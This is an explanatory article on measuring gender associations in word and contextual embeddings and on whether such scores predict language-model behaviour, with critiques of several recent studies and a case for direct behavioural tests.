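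A researcher therefore can't assume that the vector for "plumber" represents a woman just because the sentence is about a female plumber. This partly helps researchers who want to measure the model's default association, because a pronoun in the template may distort the score less than expected. But Klein and colleagues tested only one model, using short sentences, and a larger model may make better use of the context.

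### Frequency and vector length

Word frequency also affects cosines in contextual embeddings, but not in the same way as in static ones. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, compared cosines from BERT with people's judgements of similarity. The cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, both to other words and to the same word in another sentence, even after the researchers controlled for the number of senses a word has. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a frequent word's vectors spread over a larger region of the space, so two of them can be far apart even when their meanings are close.

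Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, proposed a correction. They found that frequent words have longer vectors in BERT, and they shrink these lengths before dividing by them. If α is the discount for a word, with smaller values for words that need more correction, then

corrected cosine(a, b) = cos(a, b) / (α_a × α_b)

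For a gender association score, this means

corrected score(w) = (1 / α_w) × [mean of cos(w, a) / α_a over women's words − mean of cos(w, b) / α_b over men's words]

The discount for the scored word w multiplies the whole score, so it can change only the score's size, but the discounts for the gendered words can also change its sign. Suppose a word has a cosine of .40 with "she" and .39 with "he", which gives a score of +.01. If the discounts are .95 for "she" and .92 for "he", because "he" is more common, dividing by them gives corrected cosines of .421 and .424, and the score becomes −.003.

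Without correction, the error would thus make words look too feminine when the men's words are more common. In static embeddings, by contrast, the surplus of "he" mainly makes common words look masculine, so a researcher can't use a frequency correction for one type of vector on the other. The study that introduced the 2023 correction also found that very common function words behave differently and need separate treatment. Lists of such words usually include "she" and "he", so the correction is hardest to apply to the words for which gender studies most need it.

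### Are abstract words masculine?

In the largest recent study of this kind, Guilbeault and Desikan scored the gender associations of more than 100,000 words and phrases in 12 language models. They compared these scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The 10% of terms closest to women had an average rating of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the 10% closest to men. The correlation between masculine association and concreteness was negative in all 12 models, ranging from −.066 to −.233.

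Of the 12 "language models" in the study, four are static embeddings, including word2vec and GloVe, and four are older models such as BERT and GPT-2. For GPT-2, the researchers used only the fixed table of vectors at the model's input, which makes it a fifth static embedding. The other four are recent models designed to produce embeddings for tasks such as search. The one labeled "GPT4" in the figures is OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-large, not the chatbot. The researchers also embedded every term without a surrounding sentence. The study therefore shows that the association exists in old and new kinds of embeddings, but it doesn't show how any current chatbot uses it.

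An offset shared by all words can affect simpler studies, but it can't produce a correlation. The frequency of the scored words, which can also affect those studies, is an unlikely cause, because the correlation for single words remained after controlling for frequency and other properties, such as number of senses. It also remained after removing function words, words for people and explicitly gendered words. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of the individual words accounted for roughly half of the original association.

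Topic is a harder problem, since concrete words could be feminine just because many refer to clothes or food. The researchers therefore compared words within 35 subject areas, such as substances and communication. The most abstract third of words was more masculine than the most concrete third in 33 of the areas, although the difference was significant in only 15. A few feminine topics are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

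The controls don't remove errors that come from the gendered words. One of the five pairs that define the axis is him/her, but "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". It often comes before a noun, as in "her coat", while "him" often follows a verb, as in "told him". The pair might therefore shift nouns towards the female end of the axis and verbs towards the male end for grammatical reasons. Repeating the analysis without him/her would test this.

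The same study shows that such ambiguities can reverse a result. In Dutch, masculine words were more abstract when the axis came from five pairs such as boy/girl and father/mother (a correlation of −.268). The man/woman pair alone gave +.239. Pronouns gave +.217, because the Dutch word for "she" also means "they" and the word for "her" also means "hair". The researchers therefore left pronouns out of the main Dutch analysis but kept them in English, where they cite their earlier work as evidence that the scores don't depend on particular pairs. Their analyses of other languages all use static vectors, so they don't test whether the method works on newer models.

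The 12 models are also not independent. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, and many of the models were trained on overlapping text such as Wikipedia. A chance pattern in that text could appear in most of them, but the significance tests count each model as a separate observation.

Guilbeault and Desikan also report that verbs are .29 standard deviations more masculine than nouns for things, such as "chair", and adverbs .33. Nouns for events and states are abstract too, but they were not masculine, and neither were adjectives, so abstractness alone can't explain why verbs are more masculine. If verbs and nouns for things each vary as much as the whole vocabulary does, a random verb is more masculine than a random noun for a thing in about 58 per cent of cases. The comparison is of plain averages, without the controls for frequency and length, and the him/her problem casts more doubt on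 it than on the other results. The researchers connect the difference with the stereotype that men act, but a verb's vector doesn't show who performs the action.

In a further test, people and three language models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave three free associations for each of thousands of cue words. Abstract cues tended to produce responses with more masculine scores. On average across the 12 sets of vectors, the correlation between the cue's concreteness and the responses' masculine association was −.18 for people and between −.14 and −.22 for the models. The researchers interpret this as an implicit bias in people and AI systems. However, concrete cues tend to produce concrete responses ("table" leads to "chair"), and concrete words already have more feminine scores in these vectors. The correlation would therefore appear even if gender played no part in the choice of words.

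Their analysis of Google images is more independent because it doesn't use cosines. Among search terms whose images contained faces, more abstract terms had a slightly higher share of male faces, with a correlation of −.07 between concreteness and that share. This supports the direction of the text result, but the effect is very small.

### Testing words chosen for their stereotypes

A large effect size in a modern embedding model can come from which words are chosen. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, had six language models write 23,400 short texts in the voice of Indian workers with different personalities. To score the texts, they compiled lists of stereotypically male and female words and put each word into templates such as "This is ...". They averaged the resulting vectors into a male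 and a female reference point and measured which one each sentence was closer to.

They then checked the gender associations of their lists with a WEAT-style test and found effect sizes of .94 in English and .93 in Hindi. They call these effects large and take them as evidence that the embedding model strongly encodes gender associations. But the words were on the lists because people or earlier studies had linked them with a gender. One source they cite is *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (2019), which analyses the adjectives and verbs that occur with nouns for women and men. An embedding model learns from much the same kind of evidence, so we would expect it to separate such words. The test shows that the model separates these lists, but it doesn't show that a typical trait or action has a gender association.

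Some of the lists make the problem worse. The English nouns include "king", "husband", "queen" and "wife", which are gendered by definition. In Hindi, where verb forms can mark gender, the male list includes the masculine forms of "went" and "came", and the female list includes the feminine forms. The Hindi effect size therefore partly measures grammar. A text by a female narrator will also contain feminine verb forms, which could move its score towards the female reference point even if its content isn't stereotyped.

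Overlap between the two English word lists probably also lowered the English result. "Protect", "fight", "kiss" and more than a dozen other verbs are on both lists, as is "attractive". Each of these words has the same vector in both lists, so it can't help to separate them.

The choice of embedding model adds to the circularity. Kumar and colleagues reasonably preferred a model trained on Indian languages, but they also report that an alternative separated male and female associations less clearly. If researchers choose the model that shows the clearest difference, the size of that difference is not good evidence.

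They also showed three people pairs of stories, one by a narrator with an assigned personality and one by a narrator without, and asked which was more stereotyped. The majority chose the story by the narrator with the personality in 66 per cent of the English pairs and 72 per cent of the Hindi pairs. This supports the claim that personality instructions increase stereotyping, but it is weak evidence that the score measures stereotyping, because it doesn't show whether the score was higher for the story the readers chose in each pair. A better test would calculate the score with reference points made from words that aren't gendered by definition or grammar, then correlate it with readers' ratings of individual stories.

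### Does an embedding score predict what a system does?

The best-known early study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021), found no correlation between WEAT scores for word embeddings and gender differences in the performance of systems that used them that held reliably across tasks and languages. The study trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish and covered two tasks, detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. A system learns from further data after it receives its word vectors, so it may not use an association in them, and it can pick up new ones.

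Those systems used word vectors as inputs. In a current chatbot, the vectors inside the model contribute to every answer, so a closer connection seems plausible. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Their 124 stereotyped concepts all had GloVe scores with the expected sign. They put these concepts into sentences about an unspecified person and measured how the probabilities of female and male words changed at the next position. They averaged the change over four models that had not been trained to follow instructions. When the person did something with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", the average change was in the stereotyped direction for 111 of the 124 concepts.

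When the person only encountered the concept, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", the change went in the stereotyped direction for 119 of the 124 concepts. On average, the odds of the stereotyped gender relative to the other nearly doubled (e^0.66 = 1.93). In a larger group of nine models, including some trained to follow instructions, mentioning a female concept raised the share of "female" answers to a question about the person's gender from 14.2 to 34.8 per cent. Walking past a shop is no evidence of gender, so the models seem to respond to the loose kind of association that cosine measures.

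The agreement covers only the direction of clear stereotypes, which anyone could predict without word vectors. Chen and colleagues don't test whether concepts with larger GloVe scores change the probabilities more. Even concepts they considered neutral moved the probabilities slightly towards women when the person only encountered them. A score of +.01 for "afraid" may therefore predict nothing about a model's answers.

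A study of recruitment shows how the size of a score can mislead. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 "agentic" job adverts with words like "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 "communal" ones with words like "supportive". They asked six language models to act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidate's gender was the only personal information. The average ratings were:

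| Candidate | Communal adverts | Agentic adverts |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 7.53 | 6.72 |
| man | 7.11 | 6.85 |

Women's ratings were significantly lower for agentic jobs than for communal ones, while the smaller difference for men was not significant. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for women. But women were rated only .13 points lower than men for agentic jobs and .42 points higher for communal ones, so most of the gender difference comes from the models recommending communal jobs more strongly to women. Separate tests for women and men also don't establish that the gap between job types differs by gender, which requires a direct test.

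They also ran WEAT on the adverts with two embedding models. Agentic adverts were relatively closer to men's words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The direction fits the recruiters' ratings, but the effect sizes did not show which part of the adverts influenced the language models. When the language models saw only the job titles, the kind of advert had no significant effect on their ratings, although the titles had effect sizes of 1.42 and 1.45. When they saw only the descriptions, women's ratings differed by .69 points, although the effect size for descriptions was just 1.01 in one of the embedding models. A researcher who used WEAT to decide which part of the adverts to rewrite could have chosen the titles, with no significant effect on the language models' ratings.

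The difference also depended on the task. When the same language models played a job seeker instead of a recruiter, women's interest was almost equal for agentic (8.35) and communal (8.47) job adverts. The adverts and their WEAT scores were the same in both roles, so the scores can't explain why the effect appeared only in the recruiter role.

The vectors came from different models than the ratings did, so this is an incomplete test of whether embeddings predict behaviour. The associations inside the six recruiters could be weaker or stronger than those measured. Kitahara and Yamaguchi accept this limitation and call the WEAT results indirect evidence. The adverts also contained words chosen from lists of gendered vocabulary, which makes the large effect sizes less surprising.

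### When to test behaviour directly

A direct test is better whenever the question is about a system's decisions. For example, a researcher can check whether a recruitment tool treats women fairly by giving it the same application with different genders and comparing the results. This works even without access to the model's internal vectors. It also includes the effects of later training and of the tool's instructions, which a separate embedding model doesn't reflect.

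Direct tests can also show when the effect of gender depends on race, which a single gender score would hide. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 study with more than 360,000 randomised CVs, in which leading language models gave Black men lower ratings but favoured Black women.

Behavioural tests also have artefacts. If a candidate has no education or work history, the model has little information besides gender, so the effect may be larger than with real applications. Wording can affect the result, so researchers need several versions of each prompt and a matched control. Chen and colleagues used four phrasings for each type of concept and compared "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" with "Someone shopped at some store". The change from recruiter to job seeker shows that a result for one task may not apply to another, even in the same model.

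An embedding score directly tests a system that ranks items by cosine similarity. Many search tools compare the vector of a query with the vectors of documents and return the closest ones. If a tool ranks CVs this way, a difference in cosine similarity to the query between otherwise identical CVs from a woman and a man can change who appears on the first page. The test should use the tool's own embedding model and complete CVs, because scores for single words from another model don't determine the ranking.

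For other systems, the scores are most useful for deciding what to test. Scoring 100,000 terms takes far less work than designing a behavioural experiment for each, and an unexpected association can suggest a question to put to the model. Researchers should also run their experiments on some terms with scores near zero. Otherwise they can't tell whether the scores helped them find the problem or whether the system treats women and men differently for nearly every term.
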